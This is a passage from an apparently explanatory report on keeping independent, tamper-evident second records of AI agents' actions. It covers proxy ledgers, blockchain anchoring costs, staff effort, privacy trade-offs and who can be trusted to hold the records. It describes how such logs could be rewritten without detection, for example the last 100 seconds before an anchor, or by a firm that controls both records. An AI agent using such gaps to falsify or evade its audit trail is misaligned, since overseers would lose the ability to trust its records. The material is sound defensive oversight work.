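Keeping a second record takes little computing time. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the proxy took about 1.2 milliseconds per call. The ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much space because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder kept each version.

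Sealing and anchoring a log also take little time and money. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took about 48 microseconds for a typical event. They estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, someone who broke into the system could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of its history without detection. Anchoring every ten events would shorten that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-fee network to about $23.

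Staff time is likely to be the larger expense. Somebody has to write the rules for each log format, update them when the harness changes, and investigate mismatches. Records can disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. When a cache failed in Shaw's tests, 65 calls each appeared in two records. One showed that the call had run without a decision, and the other contained the decision, which had arrived too late. A company could limit the work by keeping independent records only for actions that matter, such as payments, deletions and external emails.

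Privacy is a more serious objection, since the ledger is a second copy of everything the agent read and wrote, including customers' data. Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce this risk by encrypting each event with its own key and putting only fingerprints and basic details in the chain. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. This works if the company cooperates, but a court that obtains the key for a batch can read the whole batch. The researchers also leave open whether destroying the keys would count as deletion under EU privacy law.

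Zhao advises storing only the fields that the decision rule needs. The mail gateway in the example keeps the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, but it doesn't need the attachment itself. The drawback is that a fingerprint can show that an entry is missing or wrong, but not what the entry should have contained. That may be enough for a policy on approvals, but it usually won't be enough for an investigation into what an agent was trying to do.

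Overseers also need a reason to trust whoever keeps the second record. In Dai and colleagues' design, the company that runs the agent also runs the ledger, so it could rewrite both the log and the ledger. The researchers therefore checked the ledger against copies held by the model's provider, which the company doesn't control. The provider had stored all 708 calls from the main GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, however, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. A company that has asked its provider not to keep its data would have no copies to check against, so protecting its privacy this way would make its ledger harder to audit.

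Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future work could run the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders it is running a particular published program. This would make the recorder harder to bypass unnoticed, though an attacker who stole the hardware's key could still fake the proof.

The second record can be imperfect, but it must be hard for one person to falsify both records. In Zhao's example, the grant log and the gateway belong to different teams at the same firm. This separation is a reasonable safeguard against a faulty agent or a careless developer, but a much weaker one if the firm's management wants to hide something. An auditor then needs a record from outside the firm, such as the provider's copy or the recipient's inbox.
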